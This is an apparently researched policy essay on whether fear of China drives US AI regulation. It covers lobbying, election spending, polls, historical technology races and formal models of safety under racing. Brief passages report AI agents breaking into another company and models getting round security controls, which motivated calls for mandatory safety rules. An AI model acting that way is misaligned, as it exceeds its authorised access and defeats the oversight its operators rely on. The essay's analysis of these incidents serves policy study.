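The California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but his main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. That objection does not depend on China, so the veto is weak evidence that the warning worked. Six months later, Lehane still cited SB 1047 as an example of the laws developers needed protection from.

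An argument that serves a company's interests may still be sincere, because companies naturally choose the true arguments that help them. There is also some evidence that officials meant what they said. Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Officials who cited China only for effect would have had less reason to mention it when not speaking on the record, although they knew they were talking to journalists.

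Politicians in both parties want the United States to beat China in AI, but sharing that goal does not mean they agree on regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both said they wanted to beat China. Altman said at the same hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two months later, Cantwell helped lead opposition to Cruz's moratorium on state AI laws.

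Researchers have rarely counted how often supporters and opponents of AI regulation cite China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. It identifies the dominant themes in the testimony, but this method cannot show whether opponents of regulation mention China more than supporters do. The public comments on the Action Plan would make a better sample. If commenters who wanted strict rules cited China as often as those who wanted none, that would suggest that the argument isn't driving people towards either position.

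By March 2025 the leading companies had moved from asking for regulation to promising to beat China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). DeepSeek had alarmed them that January, but Trump had also taken office that month, so either event could explain the change. OpenAI's Chris Lehane opened his submission with a quotation from Trump's new executive order, which suggests that he at least chose his emphasis to suit the audience.

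### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think the argument does harm even when the people who make it believe it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, distinguished three sources of danger: the rhetoric of a race, an actual race, and somebody winning it. Talk of a race can make each country expect the worst of the other, discourage cooperation and make safety look like a delay, even if nobody is racing yet.

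Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025, calling the US-China race for dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West and often by people who profit from it. In the same passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the real race to AGI is between companies that are mostly American. According to Transformer's article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy never mentions AGI, and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require.

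Critics say the belief that China is racing is false but could become true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not obviously appear to be racing, at least in public, but may feel forced to if the narrative takes hold. There is little direct evidence for this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. One remark cannot show that Beijing changed course, and American chip controls have given China a much more concrete reason to compete than American speeches have.

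Defenders of the race argument can reply that a convenient claim may still be true, since several Chinese developers are close behind and aiming for AGI. The critics rely heavily on what Beijing publishes, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are closed to outsiders. The critics also have connections of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and another think tank whose ideas helped shape Biden's chip controls. Coefficient Giving has therefore supported people on both sides of this dispute, so its funding is a poor guide to who is right.

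Treating every delay as a national defeat would be justified only if the Chinese state were racing for dominance, and close competition from Chinese companies does not show that it is.

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

On 9 September 2026, eighteen months after asking for voluntary testing, Lehane (2026) urged Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to adopt mandatory national requirements that depend on what a model can do. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the requirements, which include independent assessment, incident reports, written notice when a model gets round security controls, and alignment evaluations before deployment.

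OpenAI also backed four California bills. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, it said it had not previously endorsed some of them and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. In 2025, Lehane had wanted allies to ban Chinese AI infrastructure together, but he now expected that "compatible international standards will be necessary".

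China was still a close rival, but OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company, and OpenAI now took seriously the prospect of AI speeding up AI development. Rivalry with China was evidently not a sufficient reason for OpenAI to oppose binding rules. That is awkward for anyone who took the 2025 submission at face value, but it does not show that the earlier fear was invented. Somebody who weighs the danger of losing to China against the danger of the models can change position on rules when the models become more dangerous.

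OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer predictable national rules. The shift had begun before the summer's incidents became public, since by June OpenAI had listed safety laws in California, New York and Illinois among those it supported. Lehane had already wanted a single national framework in 2025, and the main change was that he now accepted binding duties as part of it.

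### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the midterm elections, financing two opposing camps through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts. Leading the Future, which wants one national set of light rules, got most of its money from Andreessen Horowitz's founders and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The group said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News). *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Meta planned to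 put another $65 million into state races. OpenAI and Anthropic stress that the groups are independent of them, according to *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Leading the Future's spokesman said it supported national rules that would create jobs and win the race against China. Its advertisements mostly avoided AI and discussed subjects such as immigration. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that praised American technology investment in the race to beat China but did not mention AI. The group's strategists apparently thought beating China would appeal to voters more than the industry that paid for the advertisement.

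By 20 October, groups that wanted stronger AI safeguards had reported spending $39 million on federal races, and Leading the Future's network, which wanted lighter rules, had reported about $34 million, according to CNBC's count in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. In a New York Democratic primary, Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written state AI safety rules, while a group backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost 39% to 35%. Money from AI companies went to both sides, and the side that spent less won, so the race is poor evidence that spending decided the result.

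Most of Leading the Future's candidates in close races lost in November, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In September, Brockman had already backed out of donating a further $25 million. Several of the losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, and they might have lost regardless of their views on AI.

### Experiments on how people respond to the argument

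In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults and tested whether arguments about China changed their views. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned everyone else one of three short news articles:

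1. A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a National Security Council official.
2. An article on the dangers of an arms race warned of catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
3. An article on common humanity gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two statements, one supporting more investment in military AI even at the risk of a worse arms race, and the other supporting cooperation with China even if that meant losing some American advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so a person's answer to one barely predicted their answer to the other.

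Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article changed little. The control group had also read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measured only the effect of a further argument, and the small change does not establish that the China argument fails to persuade people. The questions were also about military spending and cooperation, not safety rules for private companies.

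America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, ran a more direct test. It asked people whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited development. It then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for the fastest development rose from 19% to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. Some people may have changed their answers because the prompt about China made it obvious what the pollsters were testing when they repeated the question.

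### Polls on safety rules and staying ahead

Most recent polls that ask people to choose find large majorities for caution.

| Poll | Cautious option | Faster option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if development is slower | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
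| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Fewer rules, to protect the American lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put protecting the public first | Put promoting innovation first | 80% to 19% |
| CNBC, autumn 2026 | Pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules | Continue without a pause | 52% to 32% |

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports the findings of a survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project. Eric Schmidt founded the group to help the United States compete with China, so the survey's sponsor had no obvious reason to want a cautious result.

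Two Fox News polls give no sign that mentioning China matters much to support for faster AI development, though their questions also differ in other ways. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, where the question named China, 20% chose speed. When the same polling firms left China out in May, in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 19% chose the option opposed to caution. Gallup also left China out and found 9% support for speed, but its lower figure is weak evidence that naming China matters, because about a tenth of its sample chose neither option, while almost everyone in the first Fox poll chose one.

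The description of the cautious option may matter more. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked voters to choose between being the first country with extremely powerful AI and a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach, according to TIME. This wording made caution sound like the better way to protect the country. When voters in the same poll had to choose between safety restrictions with testing and building AI as fast as possible to outpace China, 50% chose restrictions and 23% chose speed.

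Advocacy groups also report some of the strongest support for regulation. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has long campaigned for a pause, found that nearly three-quarters of adults favour slow, heavily regulated development. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 73% favoured mandatory safety measures and approval by a government board before release. Gallup and Fox found similar levels of support for caution, so sponsorship alone does not explain the results.

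People express more support for the race when a survey question involves no trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes from a survey of 2,000 people that the public and federal policy are "in sync", at least for now. Change Research found majorities for keeping the American lead and for slowing China's progress, but when people had to choose, a majority favored stricter rules. Swartz (2026) writes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that voters hold both priorities at once. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

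Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, gives the best clue about whether worry about China or party loyalty shapes people's views. In the survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%), but less likely to think American leadership was extremely or very important (34% to 54%). If belief in a Chinese lead made people want to win the race, Democrats should be more likely than Republicans to consider American leadership important. The result fits the rationalisation account, though people can believe China is ahead without fearing it.

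Polls are less informative about who should control AI. When Fox asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee it, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Supporting safety rules therefore does not mean supporting nationalisation, and many people who want caution would leave much of the work to companies.

### Opinion and policy

In 2025, Trump went against these majorities when he removed Biden's reporting requirement and tried to override state laws. The Senate's vote to keep state laws matched public opinion, but senators had other reasons for it.

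Voters may have had little influence because few chose candidates based on this issue. HR NEWS reported shortly before the midterms that AI did not yet rank high among the issues deciding votes. But in an exit poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor. The question covered both the safety of AI models and local disputes over electricity and land, so the figure probably overstates how many people voted on safety.

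Fox found about 80% support for caution in both December 2025 and May 2026, before the summer's incidents and Trump's signing of the voluntary Accord. It is therefore unlikely that he acted in September because of a sudden change in what the public wanted. The incidents made a long-held preference more urgent, and the approaching election gave politicians a reason to respond to it. In the October AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults still disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

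## What Washington did about earlier technological rivals

American officials have feared losing a technological race several times since 1939. Germany seemed close to building an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union to dominating missiles and space, and Japan to dominating computers and chips. In some of these contests the government paid for everything and owned the result, while in others it only shared costs with companies or changed the law to help them, so this kind of fear has not consistently led Washington to rely on companies.

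### The atomic bomb and nuclear power

In 1939 scientists warned that Germany might be building an atomic weapon and urged the government to speed up American research. President Roosevelt tentatively approved building a bomb in January 1942, and the Army Corps of Engineers ran the work as the Manhattan Project, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). The fear was reasonable, since two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but it was out of date before the government had spent most of the money. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and by the end of 1944 American intelligence officers in Europe had found that Germany did not have one. The United States continued the project anyway and used the bomb against Japan.

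Companies and universities ran the government's plants and laboratories for the Manhattan Project. Du Pont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The project cost $2.2 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $148 million. According to Stine, congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a blank cheque in 1944, although they knew almost nothing about the project.

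Congress turned this wartime arrangement into a peacetime public monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants and owned all the material that could be used to make a bomb. Companies could work for the commission but not own a reactor. Congress also imposed strict secrecy, partly because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while members were debating the bill.

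Washington worried too little about how fast the Soviet Union was moving toward an atomic bomb. In July 1949, American intelligence analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet test. The test came that August and ended the American monopoly on the bomb. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples afterward, and how some senior officials still doubted that the monopoly was over.

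Competition with the Soviet Union then helped to open nuclear power to companies. By 1953 officials worried that the Soviet Union or Britain would be first to offer the world useful reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let American companies own reactors under federal licence, but the government owned the fuel until 1964. Companies were slow to build, and in 1956 two Democrats, Senator Albert Gore Sr. and Representative Chet Holifield, proposed that the government build reactors itself so the country would not fall behind. The House rejected their bill. Both sides of an older argument about public and private electricity had used the fear of falling behind to support their case, much as the rationalisation account would predict.

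Private ownership of reactors also depended on public support. Companies and insurers would not accept the cost of a major accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised federal money for damages above what private insurance covered.

### Missiles, satellites and the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States, so Americans had good reason to be alarmed, but they overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. In 1958 intelligence analysts thought it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the supposed "missile gap". By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between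 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

Belief in a missile gap came partly from Soviet secrecy and boasts by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. It was also useful to people who wanted more missiles, including the Air Force and its suppliers. The build-up continued after the estimates were corrected, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The government paid for the missiles and the armed forces owned them, while companies such as Boeing and Lockheed designed and built them.

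Washington also responded to Sputnik by creating new public bodies. In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which pays outside researchers to work on risky military technology. That July Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) to run civilian space flight. In 1961, after the Soviet Union had sent the first person into space, Congress agreed to fund the Apollo programme to land people on the Moon.

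According to Stine, Apollo cost $19.4 billion and took 2.2% of all federal spending in its peak year. NASA directed the work and owned the spacecraft, but most of the people who built them worked for contractors. The fear behind the programme was justified at first, because the Soviet Union was ahead in large rockets. The Soviet Union also planned a Moon landing, but the rocket for it failed on all four test flights.

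During the same contest, however, Washington chose a private company to build a communications satellite network. AT&T had built its own satellite, Telstar, and paid NASA to launch it in July 1962. A month later Congress created the company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, and reserved half its shares for carriers such as AT&T. Several senators objected that the public had paid for the rockets and much of the research. Kennedy chose private ownership even though he wanted an American-led world network before the Soviet Union could offer one.

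### Japan, computers and chips

Japan was a military ally, and Washington's fear of it in the 1980s was mainly about trade and the supply of parts for weapons. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade on advanced chips and AI. Universities and companies did the research, and DARPA chose military goals for it: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

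Americans had greatly overestimated the Japanese computer project, which ended without a successful commercial product. DARPA's initiative also fell short, and the agency gave up on the self-driving vehicle in the late 1980s.

Japan overtook the United States in semiconductor production in 1985, according to the General Accounting Office's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Americans thought joint research projects in the late 1970s had helped Japanese firms catch up. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave American companies a partial exemption from antitrust law if they registered their joint research, according to the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003). A registered venture that lost an antitrust case would pay actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

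Fourteen companies, including Intel and IBM, founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve how they made chips. A Pentagon advisory board had warned that year that the industry's decline could endanger national security, and the Defense Department agreed to pay half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget. Member companies paid the rest, planned the research and supplied about 60% of the technical staff. DARPA officials attended board meetings but were not members, and Congress limited the department's power to change the research programme.

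SEMATECH's results are disputed. It originally aimed to regain world leadership in chip-making by the end of 1992. GAO auditors expected that American companies would only match Japanese ones in equipment by then, and would still have higher costs because more of their chips were faulty. The consortium's own final report, *SEMATECH 1987--1997*, claims that the industry had regained leadership by 1992. *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program*, a summary of another GAO review, says it is unclear how much credit the consortium deserves for the industry's recovery. A 1986 trade agreement with Japan, a stronger yen and the growing market for American microprocessors probably helped too.

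The American and Japanese chip industries were also becoming harder to separate. By 1992 IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba, and SEMATECH had relaxed its rules so that equipment suppliers could sell improved machines to its members' Japanese competitors. In 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to continue without federal money.

### What separated state-led from company-led cases

| Case | The fear | How accurate it was | Who paid | Who owned the result | Who did the work |
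|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A German bomb | Reasonable in 1939, wrong by 1942 | Government | Government | Companies and universities |
| Nuclear power after 1954 | Soviet and British reactors first | Partly right | Companies, with federal help | Companies, under licence | Companies |
| Missiles | Far more Soviet missiles | Wrong | Government | Armed forces | Companies |
| Apollo | Soviet leadership in space | Right at first | Government | NASA | Mostly companies |
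| Communications satellites | A Soviet network first | Exaggerated | Shareholders, after federal research | A private company | Companies, with NASA launches |
| Strategic Computing | Japanese AI computers | Greatly exaggerated | Government | Mostly the contractors | Universities and companies |
| SEMATECH | Loss of the chip industry | Largely right | Companies and government, half each | Member companies | Mostly company staff |

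Companies did much of the work in every case, so their expertise does not explain why some projects were public. Du Pont had the engineers to build a plutonium plant, but the government owned the plant. Expertise affected whom the government hired more than it affected who owned the project.

Whether a commercial market existed is a better guide to whether a technology stayed in public hands. As Stine points out, the government was the only customer for an atomic bomb or a Moon landing. No company could expect to recover the cost from sales. But telephone companies could sell satellite calls, and electricity companies could sell nuclear power. These two cases are especially informative because the customer changed while the rival and much of the technology stayed the same. Power reactors moved into private hands while nuclear bombs stayed in public ones, although both depended on fission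 and were part of competition with the Soviet Union.

Military importance led to public ownership only when the product itself was a weapon. Pentagon officials considered chips essential to American weapons, but they paid companies to improve manufacturing rather than trying to own the factories. Computers and chips already had a large civilian market and private investors.

The president's economic beliefs seem to have mattered less. Dwight Eisenhower favoured private enterprise and signed the 1954 law that let companies into nuclear power, but four years later he signed the law creating NASA. Ronald Reagan's administration wanted a smaller government but helped pay for SEMATECH. These cases suggest that Washington does not simply follow the economic doctrine of the day, though doctrine clearly influenced the 1956 fight over public reactors.

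A few well-known cases cannot settle the matter. A market, private capital and a non-military product usually appeared together, so it is hard to tell which was decisive. The Manhattan Project also took place during a world war, when the government controlled much of the economy anyway. Radio, which is not in the table, fits the pattern, but the government controlled an existing private industry for a time, which it did not do in any of the table's cases. The Navy ran American radio stations in the First World War and wanted to keep control, but Congress refused. In 1919, naval officers who feared British dominance of radio encouraged General Electric to form a private company, RCA.

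Famous successes also make public programmes look more reliable than they are. Stine compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. That research cost more in total, $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 prices, but many people consider it less successful. Officials had several conflicting goals, and the technology had to sell in a private market. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which financed large projects that industry considered too uncertain, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

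### How well AI fits

AI looks most like the company-led cases, because it has a large commercial market and companies already have the experts and the computers. Washington would probably have left most AI development to companies even without a Chinese rival. Private ownership of AI is therefore weak evidence that Washington chose private development out of fear of China.

AI also differs from the bomb and the Moon landing in the scale of private spending. Each of those programmes cost about 0.4% of American economic output in its peak year. With output now a little over $30 trillion, the same share would be roughly $120 billion. Private AI investment in the United States was more than twice that in 2025, by Stanford's count.

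Apollo's managers also knew exactly what would count as finishing. In 2024 the China commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI, which is much harder to recognise.

The main reason to doubt the comparison with satellites and chips is that AI models can be used as weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson argues that AI could be a weapon of mass destruction, as nuclear fission could in the 1940s. He cites the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and the military use of AI in the war with Iran. He sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the United States and China.

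Ferguson compares the present to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he calls the analogy imperfect. He argues that China, while it lacks an equal model, may fear an American cyberattack and act first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. He also thinks Washington shows less restraint now than President Truman did then. But the United States leads China in AI by months, and their products are similar, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb until August 1949. A Chinese government that expected to catch up within a year would have less reason to risk a war over the gap.

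Ferguson proposes an arms control agreement with China and a binding agreement between American companies to stop releasing ever more capable models to the public. The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that China would agree. As Ferguson says, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up, which is why the main agreements came only in the 1970s. He thinks China has reason to negotiate earlier because being behind leaves it exposed, but Soviet leaders were exposed in the same way in the early 1960s and responded by building more missiles.

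Ferguson also observes that people built a bomb little more than five years after discovering fission, but did not open a nuclear power station until 1951. There are now about 12,300 nuclear warheads in the world and 436 working reactors. He uses this history to warn about how people may use AI. However, AI has developed in a different order, with companies selling chatbots to the public before the most alarming hacking abilities appeared. In 1954 Congress could let companies into a field the government already owned, but to create a public monopoly over AI, it would have to buy or take businesses that already have owners, customers and debts.

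It would also be harder to separate military AI from civilian AI. Power reactors and bombs are separate objects, so Congress could license private reactors while keeping bombs under government control. But the same AI model can repair a company's software and attack an enemy's. The nuclear precedent suggests that Washington might tighten control over models that can do both while leaving ordinary ones to the market, but only if officials can tell them apart before release.

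### The Nedelin disaster

The worst known accident of the missile race happened on 24 October 1960, when a Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union was behind in the race, and the R-16 was supposed to make its nuclear forces much quicker to launch. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the missile's designer, Mikhail Yangel, and the head of the missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, wanted a successful test before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November.

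The accident developed in stages:

1. On 23 October the crew fuelled the rocket and found a leak, which managers judged acceptable. Safety rules required everybody who was not needed to leave, but Nedelin and about 150 others stayed.
2. A faulty control panel burst the wrong set of seals, letting propellant into the pipes leading to the first-stage engines. The rocket could now stay fuelled for only about two days, and the crew had no procedure for draining it.
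3. Managers ordered repairs on the fuelled rocket. The next day technicians carried out several tests and preparations at the same time. They switched on the rocket's batteries before returning a device that controlled the launch sequence to its starting position.
4. When someone reset the device, it opened a valve and started the second-stage engine. The flame burned through the fuel tank below.

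Around 250 people were near the rocket. The official death toll reached 90 after some of the injured died, and searchers later found two more bodies. Nedelin was among the dead, but Soviet officials announced that he had died in a plane crash. The Soviet press did not report the explosion until 1989.

The official commission found that the direct cause was the design of the control system, which allowed the engine valve to open during preparations. It also found that overconfident managers had made decisions without thorough analysis. It concluded that resetting the device before switching on the batteries would have prevented the fire.

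Haste was clearly one cause. Nedelin received at least two calls from the Kremlin that day, and a less hurried team could have stopped once it found so many faults. But the crew had started without a safe way to drain the rocket, and the faulty design would have been dangerous on any schedule. The officers in charge of safety at the site also could not order their own commander to leave, which made things worse. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) suggests that the main contributing factor was a flaw in safety management rooted in cultural and political values. Although the race made the missile important, the November deadline was set for a domestic celebration.

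### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a ground test of the first Apollo spacecraft meant to carry a crew. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. Once the fire raised the pressure inside, the crew could not open it.

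NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board wrote in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that an electrical arc had probably started the fire and that the people responsible had failed to recognise the test as dangerous. The board also listed poor wiring, weak quality control and missing emergency plans, but it did not name schedule pressure as a cause. The contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make. NASA issued 209 pages of revised test procedures the evening before the test, too late for staff to study them properly, but the board found that this did not contribute to the accident.

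*Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, put more weight on earlier success, blaming "overconfidence and complacency" after years of using pure oxygen safely. NASA had commissioned research on oxygen fires, but a top NASA engineer told Time in *Space Blind Spot* that the danger had been "our blind spot". The awkward hatch was also partly a safety decision, because engineers feared a quick-opening one might open by accident in space.

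Some evidence suggests that the timetable mattered. NASA's head, James Webb, told the committee in November 1967 that the redesigned spacecraft used some knowledge that had been available before the fire, but that NASA could not have applied it then "without major change in the whole schedule". His main example was removing the flammable material that had allowed the fire to spread. So the schedule had probably discouraged a change that would have made the fire less severe, even if nobody knowingly accepted the danger to the crew. Critics at the time went further. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme, the writer Eric Bergaust accused NASA of putting speed above safety while denying that it was in a race.

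Both disasters happened in state programmes, which had no shareholders to satisfy but were still subject to deadlines, complacency and the wish to hide bad news. In December 1965 a NASA team severely criticised North American's management, but NASA did not tell Congress. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the team's report after the fire, officials said they did not know of it. There was no private Moon programme to compare with Apollo, so the fire cannot show whether companies working for themselves would have been more or less careful.

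Secrecy between rivals may also have kept a safety warning from NASA. A Soviet cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber in 1961, and the Soviet Union concealed his death until 1986. The news probably would not have changed much at NASA, because its engineers already knew of other serious oxygen fires.

After the fire NASA slowed down. It removed most of the flammable material, designed a hatch that opened quickly and created a safety office independent of the flight programme. Congress required an outside safety panel. Senators still wanted NASA to aim for a landing by the end of 1969, though two of them, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that a delay for safety would be no disaster. The first crew flew in October 1968, about 20 months late, and NASA landed people on the Moon the following July. Taking more care before the fire might have delayed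 the programme less than the fire did.

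## Formal models of races and safety investment

A researcher builds a formal model of a race by writing down what each side wants and can do, then working out how each would behave. Such models can show when a side that wants to win would invest less in safety and what would lead it to invest more, but they cannot show whether fear of China shapes American policy.

### How a lead affects the leader's safety

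*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out an early, simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

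A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is higher by L.

1. The leader chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by choosing safety slightly below s − L.
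2. If the follower overtakes, it wins with that lower level of safety, so its expected payoff is about s − L.
3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. The follower therefore stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses s = min(1, L/e). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

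| Lead L | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

Doubling the lead reduces the danger as much as halving the enmity. This gives some support to Amodei's view that a longer lead over China leaves more room for safety work. But a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the danger unchanged. This matters for chip controls if they make the two countries more hostile. The last row could describe two American companies, which mind losing to each other much less than losing to China. But they are also much closer together, so the leader takes the same 70% risk.

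In this model, L is the amount of safety the follower would have to sacrifice to catch up. Nobody knows how to convert the measured American lead of several months into an amount of safety, so the percentages only illustrate how the formula works.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger before anyone knows which team will be ahead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, and a team gains little by cutting precautions. If μ is close to zero, cutting precautions is almost the only way to win, and every team abandons them.

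The paper compares three cases. In the simplest, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity rises.

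The table applies the paper's formulas for all three cases with μ = 2.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Danger usually increases with the number of teams and with how much they know about their positions in the race. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a team without any such information has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average.

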